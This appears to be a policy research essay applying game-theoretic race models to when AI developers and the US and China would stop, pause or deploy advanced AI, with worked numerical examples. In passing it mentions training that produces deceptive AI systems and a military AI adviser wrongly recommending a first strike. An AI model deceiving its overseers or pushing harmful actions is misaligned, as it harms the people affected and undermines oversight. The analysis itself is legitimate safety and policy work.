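Suppose A has stopped and B is deciding whether to follow. If another month of progress would permanently raise B's income by 2% but carries a 3% chance of losing all of it, B should stop. In general, a side whose rival has stopped should stop too once its proportional gain from advancing is no greater than the disaster hazard. In symbols, the condition is ∂log π/∂*x* ≤ λ, where π is the side's income, *x* is its own technology and λ is the hazard. The discount rate doesn't affect this rule because the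 extra income and the possible loss would both last indefinitely.

Applied to two firms that are exactly level, the rule gives a ceiling on the race. If each firm sees the other stop immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, no equilibrium takes the technology past that point:

1. If A stops at the ceiling, B sees it and, by the rule, stops too.
2. A can therefore end the danger by stopping.
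3. If A goes on instead, the best it can hope for is that B's technology stays where it is. By the same rule, even that would not justify the risk.
4. B faces the same choice, so neither goes further.

The argument also works for more than two firms, unlike rent equalization in the preemption model.

The ceiling can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm's progress raises the value of its prize at a rate of 0.3 per unit of time. If the firms are level, progress also wins market share from the rival, which adds another 0.5. The hazard starts at 0.2 and grows at a rate of 0.4. The table also shows the date that would be best for both firms together and the chance of disaster by each date.

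| Stopping point | Date | Hazard | Chance of disaster by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for both firms together | 1.0 | 0.30 | 22% |
| Earliest possible in equilibrium | 1.9 | 0.43 | 44% |
| Ceiling | 3.5 | 0.80 | 78% |

With these figures, one equilibrium has both firms stopping at the ceiling. Each can see the other perfectly, and seeing the rival stop prevents an endless race. But although they agree about the danger, they still accept a 78% chance of disaster, mostly to win market share from each other.

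The rule also depends on the danger ending when development ends. If existing technology stays as dangerous as it was when the last side stopped, a side gains less by stopping, because it avoids only further increases in the hazard. Stopping is then worthwhile only if the hazard is growing quickly. In the example, it never grows quickly enough for two level firms, so the ceiling disappears.

### Why each side would rather stop second

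Past the ceiling, both firms would like to stop together. Fudenberg and Koh quote the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic saying in January 2026 that they would favour slowing down if everyone else did. But if one firm stops first and the news takes time to reach its rival, the rival keeps advancing in the meantime, which erodes the first firm's income and prolongs the danger to both.

Fudenberg and Koh assume that news of a rival's stop arrives at a constant rate ω, so the mean detection lag is 1/ω. The news is always correct, but until it arrives, a player can't tell whether the rival has stopped or is still racing.

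In their main example, the discount rate *r* is 0.1 and the hazard λ is 1. A side's own progress raises its income at a rate α of 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β of 0.25. Since the hazard exceeds 0.5, both sides are past the ceiling from the start. For each unit of current income, the payoffs are

both stop now: 1/*r* = 10

both race forever: 1/(*r* + λ − α + β) = 1.18

stop now while the rival never stops: 1/(*r* + λ + β) = 0.74

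A side that stops first gets between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival finds out and stops too. If its rival has already stopped, a side can continue until it finds out.

| Mean detection lag | Stop first | Stop second, on hearing that the rival has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 3.75 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

If the mean lag is above 15, stopping first is worth less than the 1.18 from racing forever. Each side's best reply to a rival that races until it hears of a stop is then to race too, and disaster is certain. The critical detection rate is

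*r*α/(λ − α + β) = 0.05/0.75 = 1/15

(The example breaks one of the paper's stated conditions, that *r* be greater than α − β, but payoffs stay finite because the hazard is so high.)

A lag of 15 is very long here, because an endless race lasts one unit of time on average before disaster strikes. The rival would learn of the stop in time only once in 16 attempts. Even that small chance makes stopping first as good as racing, because a joint stop is worth 8.5 times as much as a race. At longer lags, both sides may race forever, but equilibria in which both stop also exist, so the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

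With lags below 15, both sides eventually stop in every equilibrium. But stopping second is better at every lag in the table, so a war of attrition can delay the first stop. Fast detection shortens that delay. At a mean lag of 0.1, stopping second is worth only 0.63 more than stopping first, while each side loses about 0.75 if both race for another 0.1 units. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if detection is fast enough, the expected distance travelled past the ceiling is at most of the same order as the detection lag.

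The formula for the critical rate also shows who can tolerate slow detection. Suppose the hazard is 10% a year, a side's own progress raises its income by 8%, its rival's lowers it by 4%, and the discount rate is 10%. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the mean lag is above seven and a half years. If the discount rate is 50%, perhaps because leaders care mainly about the next year or two, the limit falls to 18 months. A higher hazard allows a longer lag because it makes racing less attractive.

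### How much trust a stop requires

So far, each side has been certain that its rival would stop once it learned that the other had stopped. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that the rival may be a type that never stops. A government that dismissed the danger or could not control its own laboratories would look like this from outside. Fudenberg and Koh measure trust by the odds ℓ that the rival is rational, so a 50% chance gives odds of 1 and an 80% chance gives odds of 4.

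There are two ways to stop. The sides can stop together on a known date, or one can stop first and hope that the other follows. Either way, a side that stops while its rival never does gets 0.74 instead of 1.18, a loss of 0.44. What it can gain by taking that risk depends on the kind of stop:

- *Stopping together.* A side could break the agreement by continuing until it had proof that its rival had stopped. Against a rational rival, waiting for proof prolongs the danger, so stopping on the agreed date is better. But the faster the news arrives, the less that wait costs.
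- *Stopping first.* The alternative is to race forever. Against a rational rival, stopping first is better if the news travels fast enough, and its advantage grows as detection gets faster.

Faster detection therefore makes it harder to stop together and easier to stop first. For a mean lag of 2, the paper's formulas imply that both sides race forever in every equilibrium if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that its rival is rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping together at once is an equilibrium, but so is racing forever. Above 17%, a side would stop first if it expected its rival to keep racing until the rival learned of the stop, so racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium.

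Even in the high-trust zone, two rational sides may race forever, with a probability of at most the square of the threshold odds divided by the actual odds. At a mean lag of 2, the threshold odds are 0.21. If each side thinks its rival is as likely to be rational as not (odds of 1), the probability is at most about 4%.

We now hold trust at odds of 0.09 (only about an 8% chance that the rival is rational) and increase the detection rate. The table multiplies the possible gain from each kind of stop by 0.09, and a side is willing to stop if the result is at least 0.44.

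| Detection rate | Mean lag | Stopping together | Stopping first | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 0.50 | 0.11 | both stop at once, or both race forever |
| 1 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.32 | both race forever |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.46 | one can stop first, and the other follows |

The agreement to stop together breaks down when the detection rate passes about 0.43. Each side would then rather see proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself, and neither trusts the other enough to stop alone. Above a rate of about 1.79, stopping first becomes worthwhile, so the sides can again stop, but one after the other, and they need some way to settle who stops first. Just past 1.79, the upper bound on the probability that two rational sides race forever is close to 100%, and even instant detection lowers it only to 30%.

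These thresholds are low because racing is so much worse than stopping in the example. The yearly figures, with a 10% discount rate, give higher thresholds. If the mean detection lag is one year, a side needs to be at least 44% confident in its rival before it will stop first, and 92% confident before it will keep to an agreed date without waiting for proof. Instant detection would lower the first figure only to 36%. At a discount rate of 50% and a one-year lag, a side needs 84% confidence to stop first. In this illustration, doubt about the rival is a much bigger obstacle than slow detection, because two sides that trusted each other completely could tolerate a lag of several years.

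Promises matter more in a different kind of model, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In that model, if one company convincingly commits to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, such a commitment would raise the rivals' trust. But a state that could secretly resume work would find it hard to make its commitment convincing.

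### When a pause can be undone

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, each developer chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to full. Safety knowledge advances separately at a constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of a developer's full speed. Risk arises only when the more advanced developer's capability exceeds the level that safety knowledge can handle, and it continues during a pause until safety knowledge catches up.

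*Racing means* developing at full speed whatever happens. *Pacing* means that once both developers are level at the safety line, they stay on it. If they are level but slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. If one is ahead, it eventually slows or stops to let the other catch up, unless the gap to the safety line is too large. The one behind develops at full speed until it catches up.

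Whether pacing is an equilibrium depends on the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety line exactly as bad as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. In this example, the yearly figures are the same as before, with own progress worth 8%, erosion by the rival 4% and a discount rate of 10%, and safety advances at half of full speed.

| Effective hazard | Formula | Equilibria |
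|---|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | racing, but not permanent pacing from the safety line |
| 2% to 4% | between the two limits | racing and pacing |
| Above 4% | above (1 − *g*)α | pacing, but not racing |

If both developers slow from full speed to half speed, each loses 4% a year of growth from its own progress but suffers 2% less erosion from its rival's. Slowing together is therefore better for both if it avoids a hazard of more than 2%. If the rival always races, a frontrunner that slows loses the full 4% with no reduction in erosion, so it will slow only if doing so avoids a hazard of more than 4%.

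In the middle zone, a frontrunner's decision depends on what it expects to happen after its rival catches up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, in different units, of a frontrunner with a small lead that is exactly on the safety line. If it expects its rival to race on regardless, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.340, compared with 0.345 from racing. Slowing down would give up its lead for only a brief period of safety, so it races. If it expects joint pacing to follow, slowing down is better.

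Each side can sustain restraint by threatening to race forever if the other breaks the pattern, as in RAND's repeated model. Fudenberg and Koh show that, when the hazard is no higher than the upper limit, this threat works if and only if each developer values permanent pacing at least as much as a permanent race.

A developer that has stopped for good cannot make this threat. Suppose the hazard in *Racing to Ruin* is 5% a year and the other yearly figures stay the same. Each side gets 10 if both stop and 9.1 if they race, so both would do better if both stopped. But if one has stopped forever, the other gains 8% a year by continuing and risks only 5%, so it continues. If pauses are reversible, a 5% hazard is enough to sustain pacing at any safety speed.

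Even a reversible pause won't hold if it would last too long. Suppose the developers are level and above the safety line, where the hazard is a constant 3% a year. With the figures above, they will pause if safety would catch up within about 2.6 years, and race otherwise. At a hazard of 10%, they would wait up to nine years, but at 2.1%, they would wait less than four months. A proposal for a pause therefore needs a credible estimate of how long the safety work will take.

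### Faster safety work and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it raises the speed at which both sides can advance without danger, leaving less to gain by racing. If safety advances at three quarters of full speed instead of half, the two limits in the table fall to 1% and 2%, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a hazard of 3%. In the running example of a preemption race, by contrast, faster safety research that helped both sides equally led them to deploy sooner at the same risk.

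However, even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race if the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above the safety line. With the payoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's example, if safety advances at half speed, a race remains possible as long as the hazard rises by no more than about 7.5 per unit of distance. That limit falls only to 4 as safety approaches full speed. Near full speed, a race also carries less risk because it stays close to the safety line for a long time.

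Patience also helps if the hazard rises during a race, since a patient developer gives more weight to the dangerous later stages. In the same example, with safety at half speed, the racing equilibrium disappears when the effective hazard is above 1. One hazard profile has an effective hazard of 0.9 at a discount rate of 3 per unit of time. If the developers are more patient, with a discount rate of 2, it rises to 1.12 and they can no longer sustain a race. If the hazard is the same at every distance above the line, patience doesn't change either limit.

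### Progress that stays hidden

The last part of *Cooperating against Catastrophe* separates what a developer has built from what others can see. New capability stays inside the laboratory for a fixed time, then becomes public and starts to affect income and risk. A developer that secretly races while its rival paces can build a lead before the rival finds out, and it keeps that lead after the rival starts racing too.

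The longer progress stays hidden, the larger this lead and the greater the temptation to cheat. The paper's condition gives the longest hidden period at which pacing can survive. With the yearly figures, safety at half speed and a constant hazard above the safety line, the results are:

| Hazard | Longest hidden period that still allows pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 2% a year | none |
| 2.1% | about 8 months |
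| 2.5% | about 3.5 years |
| 3% | about 8 years |
| 4% or more | no limit |

Joint racing remains an equilibrium for every hidden period, so a short one makes pacing possible without guaranteeing it.

Small changes in the hazard matter a lot near the lower limit. If two governments think the hazard is about 2%, they would need a better estimate than anyone has to tell whether eight months of secrecy would be harmless or would end their arrangement.

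The longer periods in the table are probably overestimates. The model treats a hidden system as harmless and useless until its developer deploys it, but internal use could do harm before anyone outside knew of the system. It could also give the laboratory a larger lead in the same time through the feedback loop that Choi and colleagues describe. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside a company could shorten the hidden period.

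### Five tests for a proposed wait

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that an AI developer pause certain research and development whenever one of its models fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would learn of the failure and pause related work, and they would resume only after taking adequate safety precautions. Five questions drawn from the game-theoretic models apply to this plan or any other.

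1. *Is the hazard high enough compared with the gain from continuing?* The relevant gain is what one side would get by advancing while the other stood still. An analyst should estimate it separately for each side, using that side's own view of the danger. A failed test gives the other developers a reason to pause only if it makes them think their own work is more dangerous, which depends on the correlation of designs. A larger prize can also defeat the plan. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that in a large enough market, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

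2. *What can each side see, and how soon?* The detection lag has to cover the activity that creates the danger. If that is training, watching for public releases isn't enough. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a notice tells other developers that a model has failed a test, but the developer that sent it also needs to know whether they have really paused. The analyst should ask how long a side could continue in secret and how large a lead it would have when its rival found out.

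3. *How long will safety work take to catch up?* The sides need a condition for resuming that they can expect to meet before racing looks better than waiting. An open-ended condition such as "adequate precautions" makes the length of the pause hard to predict, and each side may suspect the other of choosing a convenient interpretation.

4. *Does each side trust the other enough for the kind of stop proposed?* If both must stop on the same day, the analyst should check whether either would prefer to wait for proof. *Coordinated Pausing* asks the developer whose model failed to stop first, which settles the order but leaves that developer exposed if the others carry on. It might then prefer not to run the tests, or not to report the result.

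5. *Can the sides reverse the stop, and does stopping end the danger?* The ability to restart allows a side to threaten a race if the other cheats. It also makes continued monitoring necessary, since a side that has stopped today could resume next month. Dismantling a laboratory would reassure a rival more, but the side that did it would have less power to respond to cheating. If systems already in use remain dangerous, the sides also need to restrict those systems, because stopping further development would leave the existing hazard in place.

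## Applying the analysis to the United States and China

No regulator can suspend a state's AI programme as California suspended Cruise's permits, and no court will hold a state to a promise to wait. A government can keep a whole programme secret, and it may fear its rival's victory far more than a firm fears losing customers. If its system starts a war by mistake, its own country will suffer as well as the rival.

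### Deploying now or waiting to understand

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft marked preliminary, models two states competing for a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which both can see. In each period, a state either waits or builds and uses the technology. A state at level 2 can build the most capable version it knows, or a weaker version that it understands better. A state at level 1 knows only the weaker version and understands it poorly. After each period, a state below level 3 has some chance of moving up, so a laggard can catch up. At level 3, the technology is safe and always works.

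Below level 3, an attempt may win the race, cause a disaster or do neither. The winner gets 0 and the loser gets −*e*. If either state causes a disaster, both get −1. The number *e*, called *enmity*, is between 0 and 1 and measures how bad losing is compared with a disaster. If *e* is 0.5, the rival's victory is half as bad as a disaster.

Suppose both states are at level 2, and the weaker version has a 19% chance of winning and a 1% chance of causing a disaster each time a state uses it. If both wait until one reaches level 3, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth −*e*/2. With enmity *e* at 0.5, that is −0.25. A state that makes one attempt before going back to waiting expects −0.01 − 0.8 × 0.25 = −0.21, so deploying early is better. In general, both states will keep waiting only if enmity multiplied by the chance that an attempt ends the race is no more than twice the chance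 of disaster. Here an attempt has a 20% chance of ending the race, so enmity would have to be 0.1 or lower.

Now suppose one state is still at level 1. For this laggard, the weaker version has an 11% chance of causing a disaster and a 9% chance of winning. If research is slow enough to ignore, the model gives these results:

| Enmity | What the laggard does | Chance that the race ends in disaster | The same chance once the laggard has caught up |
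|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | stays out | 5% | 5% |
| 0.6 | deploys | 30% | 5% |

The laggard starts to gamble when enmity passes about 0.53. If it catches up, it can get the same performance much more safely, so the danger falls. The laggard gambles only if its technology gives it a real chance of ending the race. If the weaker version ended the race only 12% of the time, with the same risks of disaster, the laggard would stay out unless enmity was above 0.91. Stafford and colleagues find that a race with a clear leader is safer when the laggard stays out and research makes progress.

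The paper's other main result is that safety research can make disaster more likely. In one of its settings, enmity is 0.3, the weaker version has a 5% risk of disaster, and the most capable version nearly always ends the race. If the most capable version has a 22% risk, two states at level 2 both use the weaker one, and the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. If research cuts the 22% to 20%, both states switch to the most capable version, and the chance of disaster rises to 21%. That version's risk has to fall to about 8% before the race is as safe as it was before the research.

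Both results are partly about timing. The frustrated laggard deploys when it would otherwise have waited. In the paper's leader-laggard setting, neither state deploys while one is still ahead if the risk of using their most capable AI is above about 20%, but both deploy at once if it is below about 17%. The first disaster ends the game, so neither state can learn from the other's failure. Waiting gives a state time for its own research, but neither has a reason to go second.

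If China is only months behind, it resembles the capable laggard more than the hopeless one. Widening the gap could then make the race safer by persuading China to give up, or more dangerous by leaving it frustrated but still able to gamble. Stafford and colleagues caution against policies that try to adjust the gap. Their most robust finding is that lower enmity never increases the risk in the safest available equilibrium.

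### What each state knows about the other

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) study how much risk states take, not when they deploy. Each state's only choice is how much performance to give up for safety. The state with better performance is more likely to win, and the winner deploys. The *decisiveness* of the race is how much a small lead in performance improves a state's chance of winning.

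Capability and safety have the same units in the model, and a safety level of 1 means no risk. Suppose that the state with even the slightest lead wins, that both states know the exact gap between them, and that a rival's safe victory is worth a tenth of one's own. A leader that is ahead by 0.9 can be completely safe and still win. If it is ahead by 0.45, it accepts a 50% risk of disaster, and if it is ahead by 0.09, it accepts a 90% risk. Any more caution would let its rival overtake it.

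Revealing capabilities therefore makes states more careful about safety if they learn they are far apart, and less careful if they learn they are close. On balance, openness makes the race safer when luck plays a large part, while secrecy is safer when small leads decide the outcome. In the paper's main illustration, the switch from openness to secrecy comes at a decisiveness of 6, where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a state a 65% chance of winning.

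The paper illustrates both effects with Cold War cases. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme without proving its claims, and the United States believed it was behind and rushed to build its own missiles. By 1961, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, proved that the Soviet Union could put a satellite in orbit, and the United States launched its own within four months. These cases show that both reactions are possible, but not how often each occurs.

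Risk also rises when the eventual loser can run dangerous tests of its own, because each state then benefits less from its own caution. This case fits the United States and China better than the basic model does, since neither would necessarily stop after the other's first deployment.

It is probably safer for the United States and China to exchange information about accidents than about capabilities. If one country reports that a type of training produces deceptive systems, the other learns about a danger without necessarily learning how close the race is. A demonstration of a powerful new system would reveal how close the race is, but not necessarily any danger. Neither Emery-Xu and colleagues' model nor Stafford and colleagues' covers accident reports from a rival, so this conclusion also depends on the earlier evidence about how well such lessons carry over.

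### Estimates for late 2026

The ranges below are judgements for an analyst to start from. No one has measured most of these quantities.

| Input | Starting range | Evidence that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| American lead in capability | 3 to 12 months | the same private tests on the best systems of both countries |
| American advantage in computing power | 4 to 10 times | chip exports, smuggling or faster Chinese chip production |
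| Time to imitate a success | 3 to 12 months, or days after a theft | a proven theft, or a new method that rivals fail to copy |
| Correlation of designs | 0.3 to 0.8 | matched safety tests on American and Chinese models |
| Time to notice a deployment | a day if public, 1 to 12 months if internal | inspectors, defectors or better intelligence |
| Share of expected harm that the other side also bears | 50% to 95% | a serious failure, or limits on what systems can reach |

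Amodei's figure of 6 to 12 months for the American lead, which StanislavKrym quotes, is an upper limit for normal conditions, so the lead may often be shorter. Amodei gave the figure to show that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice, which gave him a reason to emphasise how close the race is. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, judges the lead to be far shorter than the many years of slowdown that he thinks safety requires. Both are describing a lead in capability, but the timing game also depends on safety, and a country can be six months ahead in capability without being six months ahead in safety.

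*Computing power.* *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) attributed about 75% of the computing power in its dataset to the United States and 15% to China, a ratio of five to one. The dataset covered only a fraction of the world's chips and is now more than a year old, so the range for the current ratio has to be wide. More chips let a country train larger systems and run more copies of a finished one. Even if China copied an American system perfectly, it couldn't use the copy on the same scale. Having fewer chips therefore reduces China's payoff whether it goes first or second.

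*Imitation.* DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, about four months after OpenAI previewed the first reasoning model. Anyone could download R1's weights, so imitators elsewhere needed almost no time. Stealing a model's weights would be just as fast. Stafford and colleagues cite the point that thieves who steal the plans for a physical weapon still have to build it, whereas thieves who steal a cyberweapon's code already have the weapon. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet atomic bomb programme only a year or two. Improving the security of model weights was one of Anthropic's two main reasons for delaying its next training run.

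*Similarity.* Developers in both countries build large language models and train them further by rewarding good results, so their systems could easily share faults. Copying makes the systems more alike, while different training data and secret military work make them less so. In the example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a rival's failure changes the second deployer's decision only if the correlation is above about 0.6, and the estimate of 0.3 to 0.8 includes values above and below that threshold. This estimate may be the easiest to improve, because American researchers can already run the same tests on downloadable Chinese models as on American ones.

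*Visibility.* Anyone can see a public release the day it happens. Internal use can stay hidden for months, as Anthropic's incidents did, and a state can keep a secret for years. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how South Africa assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990 without other countries realising how far it had got. A large data centre is hard to hide, but satellite pictures don't show which system is running inside it.

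*Shared harm.* Stafford and colleagues describe a military AI adviser that wrongly concludes an attack is coming and recommends striking first, and AI cyberweapons that criminals steal and use against everyone. Harm of this kind would reach both countries. Failures that harm only one country probably account for less than half of the expected harm, so the range for the shared portion starts at one half. In the earlier extension of Tan's model, raising that portion from 50% to 95% lowers the prize needed for a state to prefer going first to going second, from 75 to about 19.

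### How much going first is worth

The largest uncertainty is how much would be left for the second deployer if the first succeeded.

The case for a decisive advantage is that AI could speed up its own improvement. *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, reports that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A lead of a few months could then grow into one that no rival could close. The military version of the argument doesn't depend on the lead growing. Stafford and colleagues point out that states can scale up AI quickly once it works, and that a system able to find an enemy's nuclear weapons might let its owner destroy them first.

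Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, gives reasons to doubt that inventing a technology first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, make a country powerful only as they spread throughout its economy. This takes decades, and the country that trains enough ordinary engineers to put the technology to work benefits most. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook other countries by spreading machine tools and mechanical skills across many industries. Japan later led in several branches of electronics, while the United States made wider use of computers.

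If AI follows this pattern, the side that deploys six months later loses little, so it can wait for evidence of safety. Computing power and skilled workers would matter more than the date of the first deployment.

Ding's cases concern economic leadership, and the technologies in them could not do their own research. A government that used AI to break into foreign networks or design weapons wouldn't need hospitals and small businesses to adopt it first. But turning a design into a weapon takes factories, materials and trained people, and a rival with a nuclear arsenal can still retaliate in the meantime. The two views therefore differ mainly on how much a state could do with AI inside a few laboratories and ministries.

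The running example shows how much depends on the answer. Let the United States be A, the frontrunner, and let China be B, with a lag in safety work equal to its lag in capability. A successful first deployer gets 100, and all other payoffs are as before. The United States deploys just before China would want to, at the following risk of failure:

| Second deployer's payoff after a success | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
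|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (decisive advantage) | 35% | 32% | 26% |
| 30 (original example) | 27% | 24% | 19% |
| 60 (closer to Ding's view) | 18% | 16% | 12% |

Within these ranges, the second deployer's payoff matters more than the lead. If that payoff is 30, the United States would need a lead of about 2.8 years to wait until the risk fell to 8%, the level it would accept without a rival. If the payoff is slightly more than 80, a six-month lead would be enough. In this example, an American government that believed in diffusion would therefore be much more cautious, but only if China, whose payoffs set the date, believed in it too.

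If AI speeds up AI research as much as the decisive-advantage argument requires, the American lead should widen with each generation of models unless imitation is equally fast. If the lead stays at a few months while AI does a growing share of the research, that would be evidence for a higher payoff from coming second.

### What the governments have said

The American government has chosen to move quickly. In late September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on what he calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, show optimism and let the companies police themselves. Audits might catch some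 unsafe systems, but the terms include no request that companies wait.

Days earlier, Trump had received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said that it must develop under human control. If both meant what they said, the governments disagree about the danger, and in RAND's model one sceptical government is enough to start a race. But a speech at a summit doesn't bind the speaker, and a country that is behind has an obvious interest in urging caution.

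The two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match closely, although the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". The next exchange was due by the end of November. *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that economic officials had earlier discussed sharing information about risks and giving early warning of threats.

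A working communication channel between the two governments could make each side more likely to hear of the other's failures, and it might reduce enmity. Neither side would learn from it whether the other had deployed or stopped, which both need to know for waiting to be stable. Each government would also choose what to report, and it would have the least reason to report a failure in a secret military system.

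Britain isn't a contender for the lead, so it can only influence the United States and China. In November 2023, it hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where both countries signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration didn't limit when a country may deploy. Stafford and colleagues suggest that third countries can help most by building institutions that increase trust between the rivals, or by using rewards and penalties to discourage both from risky deployments.

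### What the companies have done

According to the employees' statement, companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which helps explain why Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, favoured only a joint slowdown at Davos in January 2026. The employees ask the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a joint slowdown.

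By September, Amodei (2026) was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities, partly because progress had sped up sharply since the summer. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, Hassabis backed it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Amodei still rejects a complete pause. In November, he repeated his proposal that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports. This combination is meant to reduce the danger while preserving the lead. In the timing game, the controls give the United States more time before China would want to deploy, but they may also increase China's enmity.

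Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining shows that a step can be a sacrifice for a company and still have little effect. The company's other research continued during the delay. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The 14-day wait before using new models for research has a larger effect in the group's forecasts. If Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later and automation of nearly all office work about four weeks later. The delay accumulates because the wait applies to each new model. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half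 to five months. These estimates are medians from wide distributions. Lifland wants a longer wait.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began improving itself. A 14-day wait for each would total 12 weeks.

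These measures delay Anthropic by only a few days or weeks, which hardly changes a lead of 6 to 12 months, so China gains almost nothing from them. For the same reason, they give a rival only weak evidence that Anthropic would hold back if that meant losing the lead.

### Waiting for a rival or only behind

A state that is deliberately waiting to learn from its rival has a system it could deploy, prefers the rival to deploy first, and will decide what to do after it sees the result. None of the evidence here shows anyone in that position.

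Anthropic delayed its training to improve security and alignment, not to watch a rival. Its review after OpenAI's failure in July doesn't count as waiting either, because Anthropic was running similar tests at the time.

The Davos remarks and the employees' statement also express a wish to wait *together*, as players in a coordination game would. In a war of attrition, each side would be pleased to see the other go first. No American leader has said they would be pleased to see China go first, and the usual argument for speed is that letting it do so would be intolerable.

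China's position is harder to judge because being behind and deliberately waiting can look the same from outside. The lag of several months is enough to explain why its systems appear later, without assuming a strategy. Evidence of deliberate waiting would include a finished system that China kept out of use, or internal plans that made deployment depend on American results.

The two explanations also imply different deployment timing. If China is only behind, it will deploy each system when it is ready, whatever happened to the American one. If China is waiting, it will deploy soon after an American success and hold back after a failure that its own system might share. A single case wouldn't be conclusive, since a Chinese system could be ready just after an American success by coincidence. If China withheld a ready system after an American failure, that would be much stronger evidence that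 it was waiting.

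## Choosing measures that change the timing

A measure affects when states deploy advanced AI only if it changes a payoff that one of them considers before acting. Making it less attractive to deploy first slows a race, but prolongs a standoff in which each side hopes the other will go first.

### Making the first deployer pay for failure

Choi and colleagues work out how large a firm's liability should be. A safe system earns the firm 1 and gives its users an additional benefit *C*. An unsafe system does damage *D* to society, of which the firm pays *L*. With a failure risk of *x*, the firm weighs a gain of 1 − *x* against a loss of *xL*. Society weighs (1 − *x*)(1 + *C*) against *xD*. Dividing society's two figures by 1 + *C* gives the firm's comparison, with *D*/(1 + *C*) in place of *L*. The firm and society therefore agree at every level of risk if

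*L* = *D* / (1 + *C*)

For example, if users gain 4 and the damage is 20, the firm should pay 4. It will then deploy an untested system for one period if the risk is below 20%, which is also the best threshold for society. If it had to pay the full 20, it would deploy only if the risk were below 4.8%, because it would bear all the damage but receive only a fifth of the benefit.

When two firms compete, each still has its own reasons to rush or wait under the rule, as in the earlier examples with *L* = 4, identical designs and a first deployer that keeps 75% of the market. At a 25% risk with a 90% test, the liability must be above 4.5 to rule out the race to the bottom. At a 30% risk with a 75% test, it must be below about 3.7 before either firm runs the early trial that would benefit them jointly, so no single liability figure corrects both mistakes.

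Tan considers a penalty for a side whose system causes a catastrophe. With a winner-takes-all prize, a penalty *P* raises the preemption threshold to

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *p*)*P*) / *p*

In the earlier example, deploying costs 10, the system is safe with probability 80%, and each side loses 500 if it fails. These values gave a preemption threshold of 12.5 and a survival threshold of 137.5. A penalty of 500 raises the preemption threshold to 137.5. A penalty of 1,000, or 2*D*, raises it to 262.5, the value at which deployment breaks even for the two sides together. Tan concludes that a penalty of 2*D* eliminates the suicide region.

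But the penalty also makes deployment less profitable, which raises the first deployer's break-even point to 387.5. When the race starts at 262.5, each side still expects to lose 100. Paying the penalty to the rival would solve this. If the first deployer fully compensates its rival for a failure, *P* is only 500, but it counts twice in the comparison because it lowers the payoff from going first and raises the payoff from going second. The race then starts at 262.5, and both sides expect zero.

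Tan proposes that the deployer deposit the money in advance and lose it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not harm follows. Under the formula, by contrast, the deployer pays the penalty only after a failure. If an uncertified deployer were sure to lose its deposit, a deposit of 200 would have the same effect as a penalty of 1,000 that it pays one time in five.

### Who could collect from a state

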